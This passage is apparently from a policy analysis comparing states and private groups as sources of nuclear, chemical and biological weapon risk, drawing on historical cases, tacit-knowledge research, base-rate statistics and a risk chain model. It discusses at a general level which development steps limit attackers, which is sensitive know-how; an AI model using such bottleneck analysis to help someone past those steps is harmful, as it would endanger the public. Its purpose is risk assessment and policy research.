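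This doesn't mean that a typical armed group is keener on biological weapons than a typical government. Carus's list of 23 states with definite, probable or possible programmes amounts to more than a tenth of the world's governments, whereas very few armed groups have ever shown an interest. The difference appears once someone has an agent. States mostly kept theirs in reserve or eventually destroyed them, but private groups tended to go ahead and use what they had. The American figures for all types of weapon point the same way, with 47 attacks and only six cases of possession without use. (The true number of unused materials is probably higher, since people who hide something and never use it are less likely to be in the database.)

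If a government uses biological weapons, an enemy can bomb its cities in return. The government may also get some deterrence just from having the weapons. A secret sect gets no such benefit, and the longer it keeps a biological agent, the more likely the police are to find it.

Frerichs and colleagues reported that states and private groups both struggled with at least one step in turning a germ into an effective weapon. They thought these obstacles were real but gradually shrinking, and that a bioterrorist attack with severe consequences had a "low but increasing probability". They also reported that bioterrorist incidents had become more common over the previous century. Binder's figures, however, show that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events as a whole have become less common since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Most of these events were small,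 so the decline is weak evidence about the risk of a very large one.

### Did analysts give terrorists the abilities of states?

According to Frerichs and colleagues, experts who relied mainly on history concluded that bioterrorism was unlikely and would do little damage, and that only states could kill on a large scale. Those who started from what the science made possible thought the danger was serious and growing.

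Leitenberg belongs to the first camp and accuses the second of confusing what terrorists can do with what states can do. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) summarises his 2005 report for the US Army War College. He argued that officials and commentators had begun to use "bioterrorism" for any use of a biological weapon, by a state or a private group, which "made it easy to transfer levels of state capability to 'terrorists'". Within a few years, people who had worried about small attacks were talking about apocalyptic ones and crediting terrorists with the ability to engineer new germs.

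He found the same mistake in exercises that influenced American policy. Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack in 2001, assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. Atlantic Storm, in 2005, assumed that terrorists had a form of smallpox weapon that neither the American nor the Soviet programme had managed to make. Leitenberg's 2018 review adds that official risk assessments ran millions of simulations with different winds and temperatures, but always assumed that the attackers had a high-quality weapon and never discussed who could have made it.

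His criticism has held up fairly well. After 2001 several prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years, and it didn't happen. Leitenberg treats the 2001 anthrax letters as an outstanding exception, and US investigators traced those to a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory.

The usual reply is that a few past failures are weak evidence about better-equipped groups in the future. Aum's biologists were working in the early 1990s, and Frerichs and colleagues expected the technical barriers to keep falling. Binder also expects globalisation and industrialisation to give insurgents easier access to equipment and trained people. START's figures are also a poor basis for predicting a steady rate of attacks, because a different organisation was behind each of the three main surges: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda's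 Iraqi branch in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The future total may depend mostly on whether another such group appears, and even Leitenberg doubts that anyone can foresee the politics of the next ten or twenty years.

The reply's counts are correct, but equipment was only part of the problem. Aum could afford almost anything that was for sale. It failed with biological weapons because it had the wrong germs and people, and nobody checked their work. Al-Qaeda gave the job to someone unqualified. *Non-State actors’ pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016) accepts that such groups may increasingly acquire the relevant knowledge and skills, but still expects any attacks to be mostly crude ones with chemical or radiological materials. A well-run group with competent biologists might do much better, but there is no known example to judge from.

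## Did cost, incentives or law hold private actors back?

No private group has built a catastrophic weapon of its own, but that is weak evidence that private actors are harmless. Some may have wanted such weapons but been unable to get them. If companies, sects and armed groups faced constraints that governments did not, they may behave differently once those constraints ease.

People who make this argument usually mean one of four constraints, and each supports a different forecast. If private actors lacked money, more of them will be able to build weapons as prices fall. If they lacked skill, cheaper equipment will help them little unless they also gain expertise. If they had no use for the weapons, lower prices will hardly matter. If the law stopped them, whether they build weapons in the future will depend on how well governments enforce it. The cases help distinguish these explanations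 because private actors differed in what they lacked.

### Could a company have paid for the bomb?

The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. According to a list in Time, only three American manufacturers had assets worth more than that in 1948: Standard Oil of New Jersey ($3.5 billion), General Motors ($3.0 billion) and U.S. Steel ($2.5 billion). DuPont had $1.2 billion. Most of these assets were things like factories and oil wells, which a company could not sell to fund a bomb without closing down.

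Profits are a better guide to what a firm could afford. *Profits by the Billion*, a New Republic article written soon after the war, examined the accounts of several large companies. General Motors made between $150 million and $202 million a year after tax during the war, so the bomb would have cost nine to thirteen years of its profits. DuPont averaged $75 million a year, so it would have needed 25 years. General Motors also held $597 million in cash and government securities at the end of 1944, less than a third of the project's cost.

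A group of companies could have raised the money. The New Republic estimated that American business added about $52 billion to its cash, bank deposits and government bonds during the war. But much of that came from war orders, and investors would have had to commit in 1942, before companies had accumulated most of it and before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. The article also says the government virtually guaranteed its contractors against loss. A private bomb project would not have had that protection.

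The first bomb was therefore too expensive for any single company, but later ones may not have been. In the 1960s, the report on the Livermore experiment estimated that plutonium plants would cost about $60 million, less than half of what General Motors earned in its worst wartime year. If that estimate was even roughly right, cost can't explain why no large company had a bomb in 1965.

Aum Shinrikyo might have been able to raise the money. Adjusted for inflation, $60 million in the mid-1960s was worth about $300 million in the mid-1990s, and some estimates of the sect's wealth are well above that. But Aum could not have bought a plutonium plant, and it would have struggled to build one without the authorities noticing. Governments control both plutonium and the equipment for making it, and this barrier would remain even if the price fell.

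Cost is a much weaker explanation for chemical and biological weapons. Aum could probably have afforded a biological programme as large as Iraq's.

### Skill that money could not buy

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she concludes that developing biological weapons was difficult, slow and expensive, and that government programmes rarely achieved the expected results however much they spent.

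She thinks analysts are wrong to treat biological weapons like nuclear ones. A country cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so it makes sense to monitor materials and equipment. Germs and laboratory equipment are much easier to obtain because they have many peaceful uses, and from this officials have concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, the real obstacle is knowledge, and even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily turn into expertise in weapons.

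Much of this is tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not convey. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire crystal quality so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated his method, which involved hanging the crystal from a thread he had greased by rubbing it on his own skin. Even after watching him, the British scientists needed about another year of practice to match his results.

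Living things make this problem worse, because they react to small changes in their surroundings that researchers may not think to write down. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one step of a virus experiment. He got it to work there but not after he returned to Belgium. His colleagues thought a difference in the water might be the reason.

The time needed to gain experience also slowed government weapons programmes. Vector, the Soviet smallpox institute in Siberia, started with leading virologists and had help from an older weapons facility, yet its staff needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they understood their germs well enough to use them as weapons. Experience with one germ helps little with another, so a group that fails with one and switches to another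 may have to start again.

Nuclear weapons require tacit knowledge too. She cites research from the 1990s that found it took five to ten years to turn an ordinary physicist into a weapons physicist. Organisations can also lose this knowledge. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Book review*, a mostly favourable review of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, retells the book's story of a foam used in American nuclear warheads. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy discovered that its documents on the foam were inadequate and that everyone who had made it had retired. Finding a substitute took nine years and $70 million.

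#### Why secrecy makes it harder

In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argued that secrecy does particular harm because it prevents knowledge from spreading within a programme. Managers who fear discovery separate their scientists from each other, so a scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague nearby has already solved it. These managers also tend to promote people for loyalty. In South Africa's programme, a dentist ran one of the laboratories because he was loyal to the programme's director.

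Fear did similar damage. Soviet scientists sometimes faked their results, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of the book. The American programme was more open but badly coordinated, with about a dozen agencies sharing responsibility, and the military never treated it as a priority.

These were rich governments with large staffs. A private group faces the same problems with fewer ways to solve them, since it cannot order a university to send its best people or use an official secrets law to hide a laboratory. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, also found that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon. It concluded that terrorists would find mass-casualty weapons harder to develop than the public assumes.

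#### How strong is the evidence?

The interviews are valuable because few people have ever done this work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally admitted that it was not so simple. Former American scientists did the same. This suggests that experts may underestimate the difficulty of a job when they have forgotten how they learned it.

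Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who contributed to the Eden and colleagues collection, admires the book but points out that it never defines success. An army wants a weapon that works quickly and predictably and spares its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill a lot of people doesn't need most of those qualities. Hymans notes that the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing the other way, even though Soviet scientists were still struggling to produce a proper battlefield weapon at the time.

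This is a serious objection, because a terrorist group is more likely to want to kill many people than to want a reliable battlefield weapon. Eukaryote Writes Blog adds that the book leaves out Unit 731, the Japanese organisation that spread plague in China. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that only the United States and the Soviet Union really succeeded in developing biological weapons. Yet Japan may have killed tens of thousands of people with crude methods, partly because it did not wait for good ones.

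Hymans overstates the difficulty when he says modern biological weapons are at least as hard to produce as nuclear ones. Iraq never produced a nuclear bomb, but it did fill bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and toxins, though nobody knows how well they would have worked.

Her interviewer also worried that, while the groups that have tried to make these weapons were mostly cults and dictatorships, which are bad at managing scientists, the next one might be better at it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy would push even competent managers to choose loyal people over able ones. That is probably true of most groups, but not necessarily all, and Aum's chemists did manage to make sarin.

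A lack of skill explains the failures of sects and terrorists well, but it explains much less well why companies never had their own weapons. A large chemical or drug company can hire experienced people, train them for years and work in the open, and some of these companies already knew more about the relevant production methods than most governments did.

### Who would want one?

A company that built an atomic bomb at its own expense could lawfully sell it only to governments. Its own government could forbid it to sell to anyone else and then set the price. The company also could not earn money by protecting the public. A bomb that deters an invasion protects everyone in the country, including people who refuse to pay, so nobody has much reason to contribute. Governments solve this problem by taxing everyone.

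Private inventors sometimes develop weapons that only governments will buy. Hiram Maxim developed his machine gun privately in the 1880s and sold it to several armies. But a machine gun is cheap to build and demonstrate, an army needs thousands of them, and at the time a manufacturer could sell to more than one country. A company developing a nuclear bomb would have to spend a great deal of money before it had anything to show a customer.

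An accident at a bomb factory could also cost a company more than it was worth, and DuPont insisted that the government accept this liability before it would build Hanford. The only other way for a private owner to profit from a bomb would be to threaten people with it, which would make every government its enemy.

The chemical companies are the best test of this explanation because they had the skill. IG Farben and ICI, whose insecticide research led to nerve agents, could each have made one for their own use, but they had no use for one. IG Farben was quite willing to make tabun once the German army wanted it, so this does not show that the companies were benign.

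States have better reasons than private actors to want these weapons. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, raise a country's standing and make other governments bargain with it. North Korea has probably gained more attention from its arsenal than from anything else it has done. Even so, most countries have decided they are better off without nuclear weapons.

#### Terrorists and their alternatives

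Most armed groups want supporters, territory or a change of policy, and killing thousands of people indiscriminately may leave them with none of these. Groups that do want to kill on that scale have simpler ways to attempt it than developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and cost al-Qaeda about half a million dollars, by the usual estimate. Its anthrax project, which ran at around the same time, produced no weapon.

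Philip Egert, another contributor to the Eden and colleagues collection, thinks that *Barriers to Bioweapons* pays too little attention to such alternatives. He gives the example of the Mosul Dam, which the Islamic State captured in 2014. He asks why the group would spend years on a biological weapon that might not work when it could destroy the dam with ordinary explosives and drown half a million people.

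The example also suggests that incentives can hold a private actor back, though Egert doesn't use it to show this. The Islamic State held the dam for less than two weeks and did not destroy it. It may have lacked the time or the means, but it also had an obvious reason to leave the dam alone. The first large city downstream was Mosul, which it had just captured and hoped to govern.

Biological weapons have some attractions for terrorists. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, points out that people especially fear disease, and that an attacker may have time to escape before anyone falls ill. Governments may have added to the appeal by talking about these weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. After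 Aum's efforts failed, its leader, Shoko Asahara, wondered whether American warnings were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

Apocalyptic groups such as Aum and RISE are the main exception to the argument from incentives, because losing public support does not deter people who expect the public to die. Such groups are rare, but improving the incentives of companies or ordinary insurgents will not affect them.

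A terrorist group might also try to get a weapon from a friendly government. NTI thinks most governments would refuse because they would fear retaliation from other states. If that is right, states' incentives have also helped keep these weapons away from private groups.

### Laws that came late

The broadest international rule against private weapons is *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004. It forbids governments to support "non-State actors" who try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must ["adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws"] that prohibit private actors from making, possessing, moving or using these weapons. They must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

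Chatham House, a research institute in London, says the UN Security Council could make the rules in Resolution 1540 binding because it had classed the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to international peace. The rules therefore apply even to countries that have not joined the weapons treaties. Governments must report to a committee of the Council on what they have done. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the resolution as an attempt to close a gap in the law, since existing rules had not dealt adequately with private actors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, is mainly about what governments may do. The biological and chemical conventions already required members to outlaw private weapons, but some countries had not joined and others had not passed the necessary laws.

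National laws against chemical and biological weapons predate the resolution but came decades after the weapons themselves. Germany had both chemical and biological programmes in 1915. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974 and its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. In 1990 the United States made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons, and in 1998 it did the same for chemical weapons. It banned private atomic bombs much earlier, in 1946, but only after the government had built and used its own.

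The Treaty of Versailles is a partial exception. In 1919 it forbade Germany to manufacture poison gas, long before IG Farben discovered tabun. But by the late 1930s the German government was ignoring the treaty and wanted the gas, so the ban did not hold the company back.

Some of the legal gaps lasted into the 1990s. Aum made sarin in 1993, but Japan had no law specifically against making it until April 1995, a month after the subway attack. Also in 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime.

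These dates show that the law was not the main thing holding private actors back for most of the twentieth century. It matters more now, especially for companies, because their directors can go to prison and inspectors can visit their factories. An extra charge will not deter a sect planning mass murder, but a ban on possession lets the police arrest its members before they attack, and the police no longer have to prove a plan to kill.

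Bans also make skills harder to acquire, because they force people to work in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that the Biological Weapons Convention has slowed weapons programmes in this way despite having no inspectors. Eukaryote Writes Blog adds that most people who worked on these weapons before the treaty have retired, so a new programme would have few experienced teachers. The Soviet programme counts against this argument, since it grew enormously after the country signed the treaty. But it had advantages a private group would not have, including secret police to protect the work.

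### Testing the explanations

The table compares what private actors had with what they lacked. "Ban" means a law specifically against the weapon or its material, in addition to ordinary laws against murder.

| Case | Had | Lacked | Ban at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American companies, atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Engineering skill | Enough money for one firm to pay alone; a motive | No |
| IG Farben and ICI, nerve agents | Money, skill and materials | A motive of their own | Ignored in Germany; none in Britain |
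| Aum, sarin | Money, motive and some skill | The skill to produce it in quantity and use it effectively | Not until after the subway attack |
| Aum, biological weapons | Money and motive | Skill and suitable germs | Yes, since 1982 |
| Aum, nuclear weapons | Motive, and perhaps money | Fissile material and skill | Licences required for nuclear material |

No single explanation covers all five cases. Companies generally lacked a motive, while Aum had a strong motive but lacked skill. The law alone does not explain any of the failures, because Aum pursued biological weapons despite a ban and made sarin when there was no ban on it.

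Control of fissile material, reinforced by the high cost of producing it, best explains what held private actors back from nuclear weapons. Cheaper computers or better textbooks would therefore do little to help a private group. Cheaper enrichment might help a great deal if the plant were also small enough to hide, though governments would probably use it first. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an online forum, similarly argues that cheaper expertise makes a weapon easier to build if expertise was the main cost, but that a nuclear weapon still requires enrichment and heavy industry.

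Chemical companies have been able to make nerve agents since the 1930s, but lower costs would not give them a reason to. Sects and insurgents are more likely to benefit. They have usually managed to make or buy something poisonous, so lower costs might lead to more small attacks. To kill thousands, they would still need to produce a large quantity and deliver it, as Iraq did with factories and an air force.

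Biological weapons are the hardest to forecast. Very few groups have wanted to cause mass death with disease, and those that tried lacked the skill. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, cheaper equipment alone will do little to change this, because new tools create new problems that only experienced people can solve. She would worry more about a technology that made germs behave predictably. Eukaryote Writes Blog agrees, but points out that synthetic biologists, who design and build new biological systems, are trying to make living things predictable.

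## Can the record tell us which kind of actor is more likely?

Governments have killed far more people with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons than private actors have. The table gives rough totals since 1914.

| Actor | Weapon | Deaths | Where most people died |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Nuclear | 110,000–210,000 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 |
| States | Zyklon B | 900,000–1 million | Auschwitz |
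| States | Other chemical weapons | 50,000–130,000 | The First World War |
| States | Biological | A few thousand to 200,000 or more | China, in the Second World War |
| Private actors | Nuclear | 0 | None |
| Private actors | Chemical, biological and radiological | At least 610 since 1990, and few known before | Many small attacks |
| Hybrid | Biological | 5 | The American anthrax letters, 2001 |

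The private figure is the total from START's databases of terrorist and criminal cases, and it may already include the five deaths from the anthrax letters. The low figure for chemical weapons assumes that the doubtful Russian counts from the First World War are much too high. The high figure allows for Italy's attacks in Ethiopia, Japan's in China and Iraq's on Iran, for which nobody has reliable totals. The range for biological weapons is even wider because the death toll from Japan's use of them is so uncertain.

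The table counts only attacks, but private organisations have also killed hundreds or thousands of people with poison without developing a weapon. In 1978 more than 900 members of an American sect, the Peoples Temple, died at Jonestown in Guyana, most of them from cyanide that their leaders had prepared. In 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India and killed several thousand people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, the company that had run the K-25 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Lists of attacks normally leave out both disasters, because the first was a mass murder and suicide within a group and the second was an accident.

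States have caused more than 200 times as many deaths as private actors, even excluding deaths at Auschwitz. This record shows who has caused most of the deaths so far, but it is much weaker evidence about which kind of actor is more likely to cause them in the future.

### Few cases, many of them connected

Germany, Japan and the United States caused more than nine-tenths of the deaths the table attributes to states, all during the Second World War. Without that war, the state total would be around 100,000, mostly soldiers who died from gas before 1919. The figures are therefore a better guide to how governments behave in a world war than in an ordinary year.

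The cases also influenced one another. Several governments built nuclear weapons because a rival had them, so the nine nuclear states provide much less than nine independent pieces of evidence about how governments behave. The private cases aren't independent either, since three organisations were responsible for the three main surges of attacks since 1990.

Biological attacks are especially hard to generalise from. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, which tried to sort bioterrorists into types, acknowledges that there have been too few attacks to provide much of an empirical basis. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few recorded cases of deliberate use by states since the Biological Weapons Convention, and some of its examples are only allegations, including that Rhodesia used several biological weapons in the late 1970s and that the South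 African military used cholera.

Because of secrecy, the record probably misses many more private failures than state ones. A large state programme employs thousands of people, so a defector or a change of government may eventually expose it, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme. A small group that tries to grow anthrax, fails and gives up may never tell anyone.

### Actors, attempts and successes

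It helps to split the question into parts. The number of events to expect from a class of actors in a year is the product of three numbers:

expected events = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

A randomly chosen government is far more likely to build a catastrophic weapon than a randomly chosen person, but that doesn't tell us whether governments or individuals as a class would produce more attacks. There are about 40 million people for every government, so individuals would produce more unless each person were more than 40 million times less likely than a government to carry one out. Nobody can measure a probability that small from history.

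The answer also depends on how many deaths it takes for an event to count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used past cases to estimate how often biological attacks of different sizes would happen. For crime and terrorism, they assumed one incident a year. For war, they started from 18 uses or possible uses by states in 85 years, or about 20% a year, and halved this because so many of the cases came from rare wars between great powers. Their figures for a century work out as follows:

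| Type of attack | Expected number in a century | Deaths in each |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or terrorism | 100 | 1–10 |
| Biological warfare, smaller | 10 | 100–1,000 |
| Biological warfare, larger | 1 | 10,000–100,000 |

On these numbers, private actors carry out about nine in ten of the attacks, but states cause about 99% of the deaths. So a private actor is more likely to carry out the next biological attack, but a state is more likely to carry out the next one that kills thousands.

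The estimate for states is shaky, however. Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their figure for how many people a large attack might kill on Japan's attacks in China and an anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases. Nobody has confirmed that the epidemic was an attack, and people who caught anthrax did not necessarily die of it.

#### What hidden failures change

If many private groups have tried and failed in secret, there have been more attempts than the databases record, and each attempt was less likely to succeed. The count of large attacks would still be reliable, because an attack that killed thousands would be very hard to hide. The record is therefore better evidence of how many large attacks there have been than of why there were so few.

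The record contains no large private attacks, which fits at least two explanations, and a forecast depends on which is right. If thousands of people have tried to make a biological weapon and lacked the skill, anything that supplies the skill would be very dangerous. If hardly anyone has ever tried, the same improvement would matter much less.

Stated intentions don't help much in choosing between the stories. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. Vice President Dick Cheney was already very worried about a chemical or biological attack by terrorists. More than 20 years later, nobody has carried out the kind of attack al-Fahd approved.

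The three numbers also affect one another and the death toll. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants to contaminate a salad bar, as the Rajneeshees did. A more dangerous strain would be harder to get, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. It would make the victims sicker, but a severe or unusual illness might also bring a faster response from health officials, which would limit the harm. The paper concludes that the data needed to quantify such scenarios do not exist, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement.

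### How much can a clean record rule out?

In the 80 years since 1946, no private actor is known to have killed more than 1,000 people in one attack with a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon. A rare event can easily fail to happen for 80 years, so the true annual rate may be above zero even though the simplest estimate from this record is zero.

Suppose such attacks occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in 80 years is then e^(−80r). This falls to 5% when 80r is about 3, which makes *r* about 3/80, or 3.75% a year. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the annual rate at about 3/*n* after *n* years without an event.

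If the true rate were above 3.75% a year, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Lower rates fit the record better, so 3.75% is an upper limit and not a good estimate. But we can't rule out a rate of 3.75% at the usual standard of evidence, and at that rate the chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years would be about 31%.

The same threshold gives surprisingly weak evidence that states are the likelier source. At least two state attacks since 1946 have killed more than 1,000 people by the usual estimates, Iraq's on Halabja in 1988 and Syria's on Ghouta in 2013. Two events in 80 years is a rate of 2.5% a year, which is below the upper limit for private actors. If states and private actors had been equally likely to cause each event, there would still have been a one in four chance that states caused both. Some of Iraq's attacks on Iranian troops may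 also have passed the threshold. If three of them did, and there were still no private events, the chance that states caused all five would be one in 32. That would be fairly good evidence that states were the likelier source over this period.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rate has stayed constant. If something made private attacks much easier ten years ago, only the last ten years are evidence about the present rate, and the upper limit rises to 30% a year. Anyone who thinks biotechnology has made such attacks much easier can therefore accept the whole historical record and still be worried.

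Another method is to count attempts instead of years. START's database has 284 attacks or attempted attacks by ideological groups and individuals since 1990, and none killed 1,000 people. By the rule of three, the chance that such an attack kills that many is at most about 1%. But most of the attackers were not trying to kill thousands, so the figure is little help in estimating the risk from a group that was.

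### The risk chain model

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a risk chain model to compare the biological risk from the many people with few resources to the risk from the few actors with a lot of power. The model treats an attack as a series of N steps, running from an actor's intention to a biological event, and the actor has to complete all of them.

They made two main assumptions. The first is that the number of actors at each level of power follows a power law. In a simple power law, each tenfold increase in power might leave only a tenth as many actors, so that there are a million very weak actors for every one with a million times their power. The second is that an actor's chance of completing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors almost always fail and very strong ones almost always succeed, while for those in between, a little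 extra power makes a large difference.

If the steps are independent and equally hard, an actor's chance of completing all of them is the chance of completing one, multiplied by itself N times. The expected number of events from actors with power *x* is therefore:

number of actors with power *x* × (chance of completing one step)^N

Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event did occur, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. Weaker actors are less likely to succeed at each step, and this disadvantage compounds, so with enough steps it outweighs their greater numbers. They also found that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

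In an invented example, ten states each have a 0.9 chance of completing any step, a million individuals each have a 0.1 chance, and all of them try once.

| Steps | Expected successes by states | Expected successes by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1,000 |

With eight steps, states are responsible for nearly all the successes. Removing three steps hardly changes the states' total, but it multiplies the individuals' total by a thousand, which puts individuals ahead.

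Small changes to the other inputs matter just as much. If each individual's chance of completing a step doubles to 0.2, individuals' expected successes over eight steps rise 256-fold, from 0.01 to about 2.6. The example also assumes that everyone tries. If only one individual in 10,000 does, individuals' expected successes over five steps fall from 10 to 0.001, and states are again far ahead even if only one of the ten tries. People who agree about the technology can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about motives.

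The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful, because someone who can do one difficult laboratory task can probably do the next. Suppose the 0.1 chance of success at each step is an average, with a tenth of individuals able to complete every step and the rest unable to complete any. A million attempts would then produce 100,000 successes, however long the chain. Sandberg and Nelson partly allow for this by letting power vary between actors, but the danger may come from a few skilled people who would not rank high on a general scale of power. For example, a virologist with a grudge has far more of the relevant skill than most companies, despite having less money.

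#### When one step is much harder

Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step is the main limit on actors. For example, suppose a million individuals each attempt an attack with five steps. Each person has a 50% chance of completing each of the four easier steps and a one in ten million chance of completing the hardest. The expected number of successes is about 0.006. If everyone were certain to complete the four easier steps, it would still be only 0.1.

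So it matters which steps are hard. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* divides the chain from intention to release into six steps and roughly rates the chance of success at each. The chance is high for forming the intention, making a plan and finding genetic data, low for producing and testing the germ, and medium for releasing it. These ratings are illustrative, but they suggest that help with the early, easy steps adds little risk.

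Nelson has since argued in TIME, with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that AI companies' safety work focuses too much on a single person releasing a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups. They also pointed out that chemical weapons and non-contagious germs require different technical steps, so tests designed around pandemic viruses don't test those risks well. Their argument fits the finding that powerful actors are the more likely source when the chain of steps to make a weapon is long.

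Mauroni goes further in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubting that either kind of actor is much of a threat here. He accepts that an AI model with no safeguards could help with the middle steps of making a biological weapon, but thinks getting a suitable germ and spreading it effectively would still be big obstacles. He also asks why governments with biological programmes would want a new weapon when they have old ones, and challenges readers to name a terrorist group with such ambitions. The challenge is fair, but very few people could have named Aum Shinrikyo as one in 1990.

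### Is there one step that only the well-resourced can manage?

Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made the boldest claim about a single hard step in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023). His concern is global catastrophes, not attacks that kill thousands. He argues that an engineered germ could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread by itself over large areas and was new to the people defending against it. Its makers would also have to develop it as engineers develop any technology, by repeatedly designing, building, testing and learning from the results.

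In his view, testing whether the germ spreads is by far the hardest part. How a disease spreads depends mostly on its surroundings and only slightly on the germ itself. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while the people it infects have about 27,000 and also change their behaviour during an outbreak. Nobody could therefore calculate from a new germ's design how it would spread, so the developer would have to test it by experiment, and again after every change.

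Realistic experiments would be slow and expensive, and laboratory animals are a poor guide to how people infect each other. If a developer tested the germ by releasing it, any effects visible enough to measure would also be visible to the authorities. Montague concludes that only an actor with both a lot of resources and an intention to do harm could succeed, which rules out accidents and lone attackers. He thinks that states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war, so the most relevant threat is medium-sized groups with an ideology, such as Aum and the Rajneeshees.

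Montague's point about prediction is convincing, but his conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. He estimates that testing for spread is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, but doesn't show how he reached those figures. An attacker who doesn't care exactly what happens might also skip the tests. Montague replies that an untested new germ would most likely fail to spread at all, which is plausible for one attempt but less reassuring if a great many people try. Known germs would need no such tests. He considers them less dangerous because doctors already understand them, but a known germ can still kill a very large number of people without coming close to a global catastrophe.

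His choice of groups is odd too. Aum never obtained a germ that could make anyone ill, and the Rajneeshees used ordinary salmonella. Neither could have run the long, costly testing programme that he considers essential. If he is right about the difficulty, only states, or private groups much more capable than any in the record, could do it.

#### What Sandberg and Nelson found

Montague presents his paper as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson. In his opening paragraph, he describes them as arguing that cheaper biotechnology has created so many potential attackers that biohackers and disgruntled students, though each is a small threat, together make up most of the danger.

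The abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* gives nearly the opposite result. If an event occurs, "the expected perpetrator would likely be highly powered", and weaker actors become the more likely perpetrators only as the number of steps falls. Montague may have had that second case in mind and believed that the number of steps had already fallen far enough. But that is a further claim about the world, and he presents it as the paper's finding. The mistake is surprising, since he thanks both authors for commenting on drafts.

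Correcting the summary removes much of the disagreement. Sandberg and Nelson had already found that the hardest step limits everyone, and Montague suggests which step that is. His argument extends their model and strengthens its main result.

### A rough division of the risk

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the 2017 paper with Millett, has since given his own estimate of where the risk of a global biological catastrophe comes from. The estimate doesn't cover attacks that kill thousands.

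| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | About 80% | 65–95% |
| State weapons programmes | About 15% | 5–25% |
| Accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists | About 5% | 1–10% |

These are shares of the risk, so they don't measure how large the risk is. He assumes that the attackers are human, though probably with a lot of help from AI in future, and treats AI systems that act on their own as a separate category. He warns against taking the numbers too literally, because they come from intuition and rules of thumb.

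He gives accidents a small share because he thinks making something that dangerous would take malice and careful design. The exception he knows of is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some well-meaning scientists were working towards creating these, and he believes recent efforts have greatly reduced the chance that anyone will succeed.

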